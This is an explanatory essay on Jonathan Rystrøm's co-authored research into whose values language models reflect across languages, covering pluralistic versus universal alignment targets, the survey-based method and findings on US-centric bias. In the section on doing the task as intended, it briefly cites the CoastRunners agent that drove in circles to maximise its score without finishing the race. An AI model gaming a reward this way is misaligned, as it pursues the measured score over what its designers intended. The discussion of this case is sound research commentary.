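# Jonathan Rystrøm on whose values AI systems should reflect across languages and cultures

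## Rystrøm's position and the choice between universal and pluralistic targets

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. People in many countries and languages ask the same few models questions, including some on which people disagree, such as whether abortion can be justified or whether the environment should come before economic growth. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Since humans disagree, somebody has to decide whose values to use. One option is a universal target, a single set of values or principles for every system, whoever uses it. The alternative is pluralistic alignment, building systems that serve people whose values differ.

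Jonathan Rystrøm works on the pluralistic side. He has been a doctoral student in social data science at the Oxford Internet Institute since October 2024, and took his master's degree there. He studies how AI systems behave in real-world use. According to Reuben College's *Jonathan Rystrøm*, his first degree was in cognitive science at Aarhus University in Denmark, and he has advised some leading Danish companies on adopting language models. Rystrøm's *Sitemap*, the index of his personal website, lists two earlier language projects: the Danish Gigaword Corpus, a large collection of Danish text on which he was one of sixteen authors, and a study that used epidemiological models to track how new words spread on Twitter. He has also worked for Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation.

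Rystrøm's position on whose values AI should reflect comes from co-authored work, chiefly *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), written with two Oxford colleagues, Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale. The paper tested whether models that get better at a language also get closer to the values of the people who speak it. It does not separate his views from those of Kirk and Hale, so "Rystrøm's position" here means what the three of them wrote.

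### Where a model's values come from

A model picks up its leanings in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position*, a proposal for how AI could serve people who disagree, that when writers answer a recurring question differently, the model predicts best by giving each answer about as often as they did. It therefore learns the spread of opinion among people who write on the internet, who are a poor sample of the population of Denmark or anywhere else.

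Post-training then uses human ratings and written instructions to shape how the model answers. Usually, people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this procedure assumes there is an average human preference to fit. It treats disagreement among raters as noise.

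Both stages could tilt a model towards one culture. Many of the leading developers come from Silicon Valley, and as Rystrøm and colleagues note, they typically train on mostly English text and employ American crowd workers to rate the answers. An American default can therefore appear without anyone intending it. In an Oxford Internet Institute announcement about PRISM, a dataset of conversational preferences from a diverse pool of participants, Kirk said that it matters who, and how many people, are in charge when researchers collect this kind of feedback.

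*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* suggests that models can pick up values from their training text. The study had a 2021 version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from a range of cultures. The model recast Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty. This slant probably came from the training text, since the model had almost no post-training.

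The evidence on post-training suggests that it makes models reflect less of the disagreement among people, but doesn't show that it makes them more American. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers, before and after post-training, with survey answers from Japan, the United States and Germany. They used Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution and rises as the distributions diverge. After post-training, Google's Gemma 7B went from 0.36 to 0.52 against the American answers and from 0.33 to 0.51 against the Japanese ones. Nearly all the other models also moved away from the human answers, though GPT-3 barely moved on the American and Japanese comparisons. Gemma moved away from all three countries by roughly the same amount, and the models' answers also became less varied. The models were fairly small and are now old, and Sorensen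 and colleagues themselves call the result an initial indication.

### Matching a population

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things that a pluralistic model might do, and a question about abortion brings out the differences.

- An Overton-pluralistic model puts all the reasonable positions into its reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
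- A steerably pluralistic model takes on the perspective that a user asks for, perhaps a Catholic one, and represents it faithfully.
- A distributionally pluralistic model matches a population. For a prompt *x* and any response *y*, the model is as likely to give *y* as the chosen group of people is.

All three pluralistic targets have known problems. Presenting the range of reasonable positions requires somebody to decide which positions are reasonable, and a careless choice gives fringe views false balance. Steering a model toward a group's views can reduce the group to a stereotype. Matching a population's opinions makes a model repeat common opinions often, including harmful ones, and somebody must choose the population in advance. Sorensen and colleagues ask who that population would be for a general product like ChatGPT.

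Rystrøm and colleagues adopt the distributional kind. They argue that every culture contains a variety of stances on any topic, but that the distribution of stances is characteristic of the culture. For example, around 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with close to 40% of Americans. They define cultural alignment as how well a model's answers reproduce such distributions across many topics, and they check it against the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey.

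The abortion figures support a better argument than the paper makes. Opponents are a minority in both Denmark and the United States, so a model that learned only the most common view would give a Dane and an American the same answer. To reflect that the issue is close to settled in Denmark but bitterly contested in the United States, the model would have to learn how opinion is distributed in each country.

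The definition is hard to apply directly to a chatbot, though. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, piloting surveys and studying culture, and they warn against it where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. Rystrøm and colleagues use it to define cultural alignment for models that hundreds of millions of people consult. Taken literally, their definition would have an assistant oppose abortion in one of every twelve conversations with Danes, which presumably nobody wants. A more sensible reading, which the paper does not spell out, is that the model's estimates of what people think and its default assumptions should fit the population it is talking to.

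The three authors use this definition to make two claims. First, they object to the assumption that bigger models with more training data will be easier to align, because this leaves out the question of how values vary between people. In their experiment, better language scores did not consistently come with better cultural alignment across three families of models, but part of the claim does not depend on this result. A model could describe Danish and American opinion perfectly, in flawless Danish, and its developers would still have to choose whose values it reflects when a user has not said who they are.

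They also recommend that future techniques target distributions of cultural values "rather than single points", and that diverse communities take a meaningful part in development. These recommendations come at the end of an empirical paper, and they do not defend them at length against alternatives.

In the February 2025 preprint, Rystrøm and colleagues concede that their focus on national populations may be too simple and that researchers may need to study cultural alignment at several levels. In the published version, they call for more work below the national level. The choice of level matters for the target as well as the measurement, because a figure for all Danes is an average, and a model that matched it could still misrepresent a religious minority within Denmark.

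### Fair principles instead of local opinion

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues for something closer to a universal target. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he looks for principles that people could endorse while keeping their different moral beliefs, and for fair ways of choosing those principles, rather than trying to find the true morality and build it into AI. He argues that even someone who found the true morality could not persuade everyone by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value. Building one moral doctrine into powerful technology would then impose it on those who disagree.

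Gabriel considers three ways to choose principles for AI. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus that may already exist, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. His leading candidate is human rights, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all produced justifications for them. The second is to ask what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which the choosers do not know their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. The third is to combine individual views by voting or a similar rule. However, well-known results in social choice theory show that any rule for consistently ranking outcomes from individual rankings must violate some mild conditions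 of reasonableness.

Gabriel gives three reasons why letting each society align AI with its own principles of justice cannot be the whole answer, though he finds the idea appealing. Some societies support oppressive practices. Groups with decent but different moralities still come into conflict. And advanced AI may turn out to be a global technology, like the internet, that is hard to divide by country.

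These are strong reasons, and a pluralist should accept most of them. The best reply is that shared principles leave too much open. Gabriel notes that negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but give little guidance on which goals to pursue, while positive rights, such as a claim to health care, give more guidance but have less support. Neither kind settles how a model should discuss abortion with a Dane. If nobody deliberately decides how models should handle such questions, the training text and the raters will determine it.

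Another worry is who writes the principles. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found them converging on five principles, including transparency and privacy. Private industry had produced the largest share of the documents, while Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in them. A universal target based on such a consensus could reproduce the cultural bias it was meant to avoid.

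Rystrøm makes neither reply. He, Kirk and Hale complain that AI companies represent a narrow slice of human experience. This resembles the worry about who writes the principles, but they are criticizing the firms that build models and do not discuss Gabriel's proposal.

### Doing the task as intended

A different critic would say that all of this asks too much of alignment, because a model is aligned when it does what its user intended, and nobody needs to define the good. Gabriel describes closing the gap between instruction and intention as a goal with wide support among technical researchers. His example is an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. It drove its boat in endless circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race. Its designers could recognise this as a failure without a theory of justice.

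There are good reasons to hold this view. Much of what people want from a model is ordinary work, like fixing code or translating a letter, and a model that does it well is useful to Danes and Americans alike. The view also doesn't require developers to decide what a culture believes.

Gabriel's reply is the best one available. To grasp what someone means by an instruction, a system may need to understand the culture, institutions and practices that give the words their implied meaning, so following intentions may still require attention to culture. Intentions can also be harmful or misinformed, and they don't cover every case, so a system that acts quickly or in circumstances nobody foresaw has to fall back on defaults. The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* adds that researchers often seem to picture a single user whose preferences the system should learn, although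 humans are not aligned with one another at any level above the individual. A system that simply obeys cannot satisfy two people with opposed intentions.

Rystrøm comes close to making the point about defaults. He and his co-authors observe that users seldom mention their nationality or background, and they cite earlier work arguing that people who write in a language expect culturally appropriate replies in it. But they use this to justify the design of their prompts, not to answer the intention view. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues came closer in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), where they wrote that AI agents working for public bodies inherently make small discretionary decisions about which information to include and how to present it. They were concerned with the legitimacy of government, not culture. Still, if an agent that compiles evidence for a policy document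 must decide what to leave out, then telling it to "just do the task" does not keep values out of the task. Applying the remark to cultural values is an inference that Rystrøm does not draw in either paper.

The intention view does expose one weakness in a survey-based target, which is that surveys record what people think about abortion or work but not what they want from an AI system. A Dane with a firm view on abortion, for example, may want a model to avoid the subject. In *Rethinking AI cultural alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) criticise the common practice of taking predefined values from standardised surveys and embedding them in AI. They argue that researchers must understand people's cultural values in the context of particular systems. Drawing on a case study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they also argue that a system's cultural alignment depends on how people structure their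 interactions with it.

### When most people are wrong

The hardest objection to matching a population's values is moral. Suppose 70% of a country's people believe that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. A model that matches this population perfectly will produce that opinion in seven out of ten simulated respondents. It will be culturally aligned, but if the same opinion shapes its hiring advice, it will help keep women out of work.

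Gabriel's philosophical argument for the objection is that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself establish what ought to be done, because people can be mistaken. He adds that people have preferences about how others should live, and that a system that automatically counts those preferences may restrict other people's freedom. Asking the women themselves does not fully solve the problem. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation and come to want less. Some of the women in the 70% may have done this, and such data would carry the discrimination into the model.

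Matching a population's distribution of views is not the same as majority rule. If 70% of people side against women, a model that matches them still sides with women in the other 30% of its answers, whereas a model that targets only the most common view never does. This defence follows from Rystrøm's preference for distributions over single points, though he and his co-authors do not use it against this objection. It is a weak defence, because siding with women 30% of the time hardly makes the model acceptable.

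A better defence is that one can compare a model with Danish or American opinion to learn whose views it resembles, without holding that it ought to resemble either. Much of the paper makes this kind of comparison, and Rystrøm and his co-authors present their work partly as a help to people who examine and audit models. But they also call for techniques that align models with distributions of values, which would make the survey results a target for models as well as a way to measure them.

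The position needs a limit on which opinions a model may match. Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining matching with a window of reasonable answers, so that a harmful opinion is not included merely because it is common. Gabriel's human rights could set the limits of this window, and local distributions could guide the model within it. This seems to be the most defensible version of pluralism, but it makes a concession, because the limit is itself a universal target and people will disagree about where to set it. Some of the 70% would call their view of men and jobs perfectly reasonable. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale propose no such limit, and the community participation they ask for would not necessarily supply one, since the communities may share the opinion in question. The objection therefore counts against their recommendation wherever a developer would train a model to match survey opinion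 without a filter.

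## How the experiment compares models with populations

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale compared the share of a real population that favours something with the share that does in a population simulated by a model. Their published paper of September 2025 describes the method, and the preprint's appendices give the questions and the exact prompt.

### From survey answers to shares

The human figures come from the joint World Values Survey dataset for 2017 to 2022. Its samples of adults in 92 countries represent each country by gender, age, education and religion. Rystrøm and colleagues kept the questions on which a person can be clearly for or against something and dropped those with several unordered choices, which left 35 topics. Respondents say, for instance, whether divorce, the death penalty or dodging a fare can be justified, whether they have confidence in the press, and whether men make better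 political leaders than women.

A few of the topics are not really values. How often someone attends religious services is a habit, and whether officials count votes fairly is partly a question of fact. A Dane and a Brazilian with identical values could correctly give different answers about vote counting in their own countries.

The three authors then turn every answer into a yes or a no and compute the value polarity score, the share of a population in favour. For a population *P* and a topic *q*:

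score(*P*, *q*) = Σ *wᵢAᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Both sums run over the people in *P* who answered *q*. *Aᵢ* is 1 if person *i* is in favour and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is that person's survey weight, which corrects for groups the survey reached too rarely or too often. If 80% of Danish respondents support same-sex marriage after weighting, Denmark scores 0.8 on that topic. Denmark is represented by a list of these scores, one per topic. Reducing answers to yes or no discards strength of feeling, so someone who mildly accepts divorce counts the same as someone who fully accepts it.

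### Ten imagined interviews

To get matching figures from a model, Rystrøm and colleagues describe a researcher who "interviews 10 representative citizens" about a topic, and ask for a plausible short summary of each interview in a numbered list. They reject asking the model directly whether it supports abortion, or what proportion of people do, because models tend to agree too readily with whatever they are asked about, few users talk to them in this way, and the answers vary too little to compare with a population. Hardly anybody types the interview prompt into a chatbot either, so the appeal to realistic use is not very convincing. The point about variation is more convincing, since ten imagined citizens can disagree with one another.

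The prompt names no country. A prompt in Danish stands for a Danish user, because the aim is to see what the model assumes by default, not how well it can imitate a Dane on request. A model's answers agree less across languages than within one language, so the language of the prompt does change the answers. This comparison cannot show, however, that the Danish answers became more Danish.

To avoid depending on one phrasing, the researchers wrote five wordings of each of the 35 topics and ten versions of the instruction. For example, "Men make better political leaders than women do" could become a claim that politics suits men better. This gave 1,750 possible prompts, from which they drew 300. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, translated the prompts, and the researchers checked the translations. After they threw out answers in the wrong format or language, between 111 and 299 remained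 for each pairing of model and language.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, then labels each imagined interview pro, con or null. The score is the number of pros divided by the total number of pros and cons. In the paper's example, an answer with seven pros, one con and two nulls scores 7/8 = 0.875. Because the score excludes nulls, an answer with one pro and nine nulls would get the maximum score of 1.

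Rystrøm and his co-authors labelled 200 statements by hand to check the labelling model. The model agreed with them on 91%, and its value polarity scores were off by 4.5% on average. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the scores. They had revised the prompt and changed the labelling model until the results satisfied them, and they don't mention using new statements for the final test. The 91% may therefore slightly overstate the model's accuracy. Still, the labelling is probably not the weakest part of the method.

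The choice of languages helps test whether a model's leanings come from its training text or from post-training. Most Danish speakers live in Denmark, and most Dutch speakers live in the Netherlands, though many live in Belgium. Danish prompts should produce opinions like those of Danes if leanings come from the training text, even though little of that text is in Danish, and opinions like those of Americans if they come from post-training, which is mostly in English. Portuguese has large populations of speakers in two rather different countries, Portugal and Brazil. English is spoken in many countries, so it allows a comparison of the United States with countries like Kenya and the United Kingdom.

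### What a rank correlation misses

Rystrøm and colleagues compare a model's list of scores with a population's using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure uses only the order of the scores, from the most popular topic to the least. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of topics and *d* is the difference between a topic's two ranks.

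This has an awkward consequence, which an invented example makes plain. None of the figures below are real.

| Topic | Danes in favour | Flat model | Close model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce is justifiable | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Confidence in labour unions | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The death penalty is justifiable | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Men have more right to scarce jobs | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

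The flat model puts the five topics in the Danish order, so every *d* is 0 and the correlation is 1. Yet its shares are off by 31 percentage points on average, and its answers show Danes almost evenly divided over whether men should get jobs first. The close model is off by only 1.4 points on average, but it swaps the top two topics. Σ*d*² is therefore 2, and its correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, which is lower than the flat model's even though the close model is much better. Pearson correlation does use the sizes of the scores, but it would barely help, because the flat model still gets 0.98. Reporting the average gap alongside the correlation would have revealed the problem.

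The paper defines cultural alignment as reproducing a population's distribution of opinion, but its measure is looser, because a rank correlation would not distinguish a model that flattens differences in opinion from one that exaggerates them. Real models can flatten differences in roughly this way. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' scores for all countries were close together, near the middle of the scale, on nearly all of six cultural dimensions. Models can also exaggerate differences. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four recent models estimate how people in 90 societies rate 150 everyday scenarios, such as laughing or flirting in a given place. The differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' estimates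 as in reality, but within a society, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did.

The experiment also treats every topic separately, although people's opinions on different topics are linked. Someone who wants a larger role for religion, for example, is more likely to think that mothers of small children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured whether models' answers are linked in the same way as people's. One Mistral model came about as close to average American opinion as Western countries come to each other. But the links between its answers differed from those between Americans' answers by 1.62 on Libovický's measure, while human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. Rystrøm and colleagues ask about one topic per prompt, with new imagined citizens each time, so their method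 cannot measure these links.

### The two regressions

With the alignment scores in hand, the authors fit two statistical models. The capability regression relates language skill to alignment across nine models in three families. Google's Gemma and the research institute AI2's OLMo come in several sizes, which shows the effect of scale. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o show how a commercial product developed. In words, the regression predicts alignment as the sum of three parts:

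- a starting level for each individual model;
- an effect of self-consistency, which can differ by language;
- an effect of multilingual capability, which can differ by both family and language.

The last part is the one of interest. If it is positive for Gemma in Danish, then among equally self-consistent Gemma models, those with better Danish tend to match Danish opinion better.

A model's multilingual capability is its average score on three or four standard tests in the language. According to the preprint, the Danish tests include one on idioms, the Portuguese ones include the Brazilian bar exam, and the English ones include school mathematics and writing code. A higher English score therefore partly reflects programming ability. Each family has only three models, so each family's capability effect in a language is estimated from three capability scores. Collecting 300 answers from each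 model measures its behaviour more precisely but doesn't increase the number of models, so the regression may look more certain than three models can justify.

To measure a model's self-consistency, Rystrøm and his co-authors ask it about the same topics repeatedly in different wordings, compute the rank correlation between the resulting scores, and adjust it for labelling errors. A model that always gives the same shares scores 1, and one that answers at random scores 0. Repeatedly resampling the human survey responses gives scores between 0.66 and 0.84.

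The experiment controls for how consistently a model answers because noise lowers correlations. By the standard formula for measurement error, a model whose repeated answers correlate at 0.49 can be expected to reach only about 0.7 (the square root of 0.49) against a perfectly measured population, even if its underlying leanings match that population exactly. If the correlation between its repeated answers rose to 0.81, the ceiling would rise to 0.9, and the model would appear to have moved closer to Danish values when its answers had only become more consistent.

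Controlling for consistency has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. If better language skills make a model more consistent, and consistency raises its alignment score, then the regression's estimate for capability leaves out that part of the effect. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will match Danes better overall would want the total effect.

The US regression is simpler. For each model and language, it compares how closely the model's answers match American opinion with how closely they match opinion where people speak the language natively. The authors call a closer match with American opinion US-centric bias. This regression doesn't control for self-consistency, but that matters less here because erratic answers match both Danish and American opinion less well. Noise can still shrink the gap between the two and hide a bias.

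### Whether the leanings are stable enough to measure

This comparison assumes that a model's leanings stay the same when the format of a question changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the assumption on five leading models of the time and found that it often failed. They put 180 opinion questions to the models and changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

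They found similar problems when they looked at choices instead of stated opinions. They had models rate job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist, or focused on the long or short term. The models' preferences changed considerably when they had to give a reason before the rating. In a further experiment, they revisited a report that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison that offered it, and a ranking of countries appeared when that option was removed.

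Rystrøm and colleagues reply that they examine aggregate distributions instead of individual answers and explicitly control for consistency. This answers much of the challenge. Their imagined interviews have no answer options to reverse, and averaging over many wordings cancels out the effects peculiar to any one. The consistency control guards against mistaking a more consistent model for a better-aligned one.

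Averaging, however, does not remove a distortion that all 300 prompts share. Each asks for ten interviews in a numbered list, a format that may push a model towards neatly balanced panels or towards the sort of people who feature in news reports. Repeating the experiment with a second format, perhaps imagined letters to a newspaper, would have been the natural test. The treatment of nulls is a related problem, and close to what Khan and colleagues found with GPT-4o. A model that generates eight undecided citizens and two supporters gets the same score as one that generates ten supporters.

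Later work suggests that the worry still applies. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten values questions to twelve models and compared how much one model's answers varied with resampling and rewording with how much the models differed from each other. The variation within a model was larger in 49 of 117 usable cases. They asked for single answers in English, so this figure does not apply to averages of imagined interviews. Their more general point does apply to those averages, because a stable answer can still fail to measure culture and a consistency control can only help with stability.

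Rystrøm and his co-authors concede that noise remains a major limit on this kind of analysis. Khan and colleagues do not consider such evaluations fundamentally invalid, but recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and deliberately try to overturn their own results. The reply answers the concern about random noise but leaves open how far the results depend on the interview format.

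### Language, belief and what countries share

Even if its measurements were perfectly stable, the experiment would still use language as a stand-in for culture, though Kenyans, Texans and many Danes all write to chatbots in English. In the preprint, Rystrøm and colleagues accept that the link is looser for languages spread over many cultures, and they suggest that future methods should not rely on language alone. Models also differ in how they react to a change of language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports a comparison in which the prompt always stated the user's country and only the language changed. Switching from English to the native language made Claude's answers less individualist and Gemini's more individualist. A shared language can also hide differences between countries. None of the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested reproduced the measured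 difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic, even when the country was named.

The imagined interviews are also better evidence of what a model expects people to think than of how it will treat them. In the paper, they are treated as evidence of the model's own latent opinions. But someone who predicts that most of a village will oppose divorce is describing the village, and may not share its view. Likewise, a model could describe Danish opinion accurately and still give advice that reflects quite different values, or describe it badly and give advice that suits Danes. Work by Shen and colleagues, summarised in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), found that the values researchers elicit from models correlate only weakly with what the models do in situations where values matter.

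The countries in the study largely agree with each other, with most correlations between their value polarity scores lying between 0.7 and 0.95. Hardly anyone in any country approves of taking bribes, for instance, so a model that has learned this gets a higher alignment score for every country. If Danish and American scores correlated at 0.9, a model that copied American opinion perfectly would score 0.9 for Denmark without knowing anything about Danes. A high alignment score is therefore weak evidence of local knowledge, and the US regression has to rely on the small differences between countries.

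Eriksson and colleagues avoid this by taking one scenario at a time and checking whether a model correctly predicts which societies accept it more. Matching judgments that all societies share therefore doesn't raise the correlation. The average correlations were only 0.23 to 0.33. Rystrøm and colleagues could not easily have done the same, because their prompts differ only by language, and four languages give only four sets of answers per model.

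## What the experiment found and how far other studies agree

### Language skill and alignment

Rystrøm and colleagues tested three model families in four languages, which makes twelve pairings. In six of the pairings, models with better language scores had higher cultural alignment. In two, alignment fell as language scores rose, and in the other four the researchers could not tell the effect from zero. The table gives the estimated effects with self-consistency held constant.

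| Family | English | Portuguese | Danish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (Google) | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo 2 (AI2) | unclear (0.07) | unclear (0.01) | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| GPT turbo series (OpenAI) | −0.24 | −0.30 | unclear (0.05) | unclear (0.05) |

This result is more mixed than some later work suggests. *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a study of the amount of cultural content in training datasets, cites the paper as finding no correlation between language capabilities and cultural alignment, although half the pairings showed one. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review, stays closer to the paper's wording, citing it for the point that multicultural competence does not follow automatically.

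The three OpenAI models have only about two distinct levels of language skill. In the preprint's test scores, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both averaged 88% in English and 74% in Danish, and they were within a point of each other in Dutch. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 60% in English, 67% in Danish and 60% in Dutch. If the published paper used the same scores, its regression effectively compares one older model with two newer ones in these languages. Anything else OpenAI changed between them, including the post-training, could then be mistaken for an effect of language skill. The effect in English is also small. If capability runs from 0 to 1, a coefficient of −0.24 means that going from GPT-3.5 Turbo's English score to GPT-4o's lowers the expected alignment by about 0.07.

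Comparing the effects across languages is risky too, because each language has its own tests.

Rystrøm and his co-authors suggest that a capability threshold might explain why the families differ. Better language skills would help a model follow instructions at all until it reached the threshold, after which other things, such as the preferences of developers and raters, would matter more. The preprint's scores fit this fairly well, since Gemma's smallest model averaged only 30% in Danish and its largest 66%, which is roughly where OpenAI's models begin. But a threshold alone would make alignment level off, and for OpenAI's models it fell in two languages. A good test would use one family with models on both sides of the threshold. The preprint proposed Qwen2.5, whose models range from 500 million to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The published paper instead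 added OLMo, whose models range from 7 to 32 billion.

Self-consistency had a strong effect in every language, with coefficients from 0.405 to 0.723. Other things equal, a model whose repeated answers had a correlation 0.1 higher scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher on alignment. The models were generally less consistent than resampled human surveys, even in English.

The best alignment score was about 0.7, near the low end of the correlations between countries. The best model therefore resembled its target population about as closely as a fairly dissimilar foreign country does. Noise in the answers explains some of the shortfall.

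### American opinion in four languages

In English and Portuguese, all nine models matched American opinion better than local opinion, but only one did in Danish and none did in Dutch. For English, "local" means the countries other than the United States where people speak it natively, such as the United Kingdom and Kenya. Gemma's smallest model leaned more towards American opinion than most, except in Dutch, but no model family moved steadily towards or away from American opinion as its models improved.

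These counts contradict the common belief that models express American values in every language. They are less convincing because the preprint, which covered only Gemma and OpenAI models, found nearly the opposite.

| Result | Preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| US-centric bias in English | 6 of 6 models | 9 of 9 |
| US-centric bias in Portuguese | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| US-centric bias in Danish | 3 of 6 | 1 of 9 |
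| US-centric bias in Dutch | 5 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| Capability effect for OpenAI, English | +0.11 | −0.24 |
| Capability effect for OpenAI, Portuguese | unclear (0.09) | −0.30 |
| Capability effect for OpenAI, Dutch | −0.19 | unclear (0.05) |
| Capability effect for Gemma | positive in all four languages | positive in all four languages |
| Best alignment score | about 0.4 | about 0.7 |

Between the two versions, the researchers replaced the labelling model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-4.1 mini. They also added OLMo and changed the measure of self-consistency. Because they made these changes together, readers cannot tell from the two papers which change reversed the results.

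Adding OLMo cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the results also changed for the six models that appear in both the preprint and the published paper. All six gained an American lean in Portuguese, and the five that had one in Dutch lost it. The new consistency measure is also an unlikely cause, since the published regression for US-centric bias does not control for consistency. Of the three changes, the labelling is therefore the most likely cause. A less accurate labelling model adds noise, which could explain the preprint's low alignment scores. But random noise would only shrink an American lean, so to reverse one, GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors would have had to differ systematically between languages. Some other change, such as a fresh set of answers from the models, may also have contributed.

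The general claim that better language skills do not guarantee better cultural alignment holds in both versions. Alignment rose with language skill for Gemma but not reliably for OpenAI, and self-consistency mattered a great deal. The American lean in English also appears in both versions. The findings for Portuguese and Dutch, and the direction of OpenAI's effect in English, need replication before anyone relies on them.

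### Uniform text or a Western default

Rystrøm and two co-authors attribute the difference between languages to the training text. Most Danish text comes from one country, so it reflects a fairly uniform set of values, which can counteract a model's American lean. English and Portuguese text comes from several countries with different values. The researchers limit the claim to Western European languages with a moderate amount of text. They suggest testing it on other languages that several countries share, like Spanish and Swahili, and on languages mostly spoken in one country, like Japanese.

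Four languages are too few to establish this, and English is a poor test. The United States is a country of native English speakers and presumably produces much of the English text, so a model that simply learned from that text would lean American. Without English, Portuguese is the only language in the study where models matched a foreign country better than Portuguese-speaking countries, and in the preprint no model did.

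The published counts would also fit a simpler explanation, that the models give much the same secular and liberal answers in every language. Such answers would probably match opinion in Denmark and the Netherlands better than in the United States, where far more people oppose abortion. They would also match opinion in the United States better than in Kenya, and perhaps better than in Brazil. The pattern across languages would then look much as it does, even if the models had learned nothing about Danes from Danish text. One could test this by comparing the models' English answers with Danish opinion. If those answers also fit Denmark better than the United States, Danish text is not the reason for the closer match.

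A study of many more countries gives some support to the simpler explanation. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, answer 13 questions from the World Values Survey by rating from 1 to 10 how far actions such as divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified. They used the survey's own wording in each language, asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The answers varied considerably between languages, but they matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

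If uniform text were enough, languages such as Thai and Vietnamese, which are also spoken mainly in one country, should do about as well as Danish. The general pattern in Vicario and colleagues' study suggests that they don't, though a shortage of text in those languages could also explain this pattern.

Their results also differ by topic, which a single correlation over 35 topics would hide:

- On abortion, homosexuality and other personal matters, the model's answers clustered around Western values in every language. The results section calls the model more restrictive than people outside the West, but the discussion implies that it was more permissive.
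- On bribes, fare dodging and tax cheating, it condemned the behaviour more harshly than people did in most countries.
- On political violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's did.

Rystrøm and his co-authors name Japanese as a language for future tests, and an older study had already found problems with it. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how they would feel in 19 situations where cultures differ, such as guests keeping their shoes on indoors. They gave the cultural context either by writing the prompt in the culture's language or by adding an English sentence such as "You live in Japan." Eight volunteers, two for each of four languages, then rated how well the answers fitted what a native speaker would say. For Chinese and Japanese, prompts in the language produced less fitting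 answers than English prompts with the added sentence. When asked in English about confronting a friend at the friend's home in Japan, GPT-4 described nerves and anxiety, but when asked in Japanese, it described the confrontation as fun and exciting.

Havaldar and colleagues also looked for a cause inside an older kind of language model, which represents each phrase as a point in space. They measured the distances between 271 emotions in each language and compared the pattern with the English one. When each language had its own model, the correlations with English were 0.22 for Spanish, 0.21 for Chinese and 0.06 for Japanese. Inside one multilingual model, they rose to 0.63, 0.44 and 0.49. Learning many languages together may therefore pull the way a model represents emotions in other languages towards English. But some of the rise could come from comparing languages within one model instead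 of across models with different training data.

Newer models also misrepresent Japanese values, but in a less American direction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advise people from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (favouring the group) to 5 (favouring the individual). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the user's country. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan, where the advice was more group-oriented than the survey answers.

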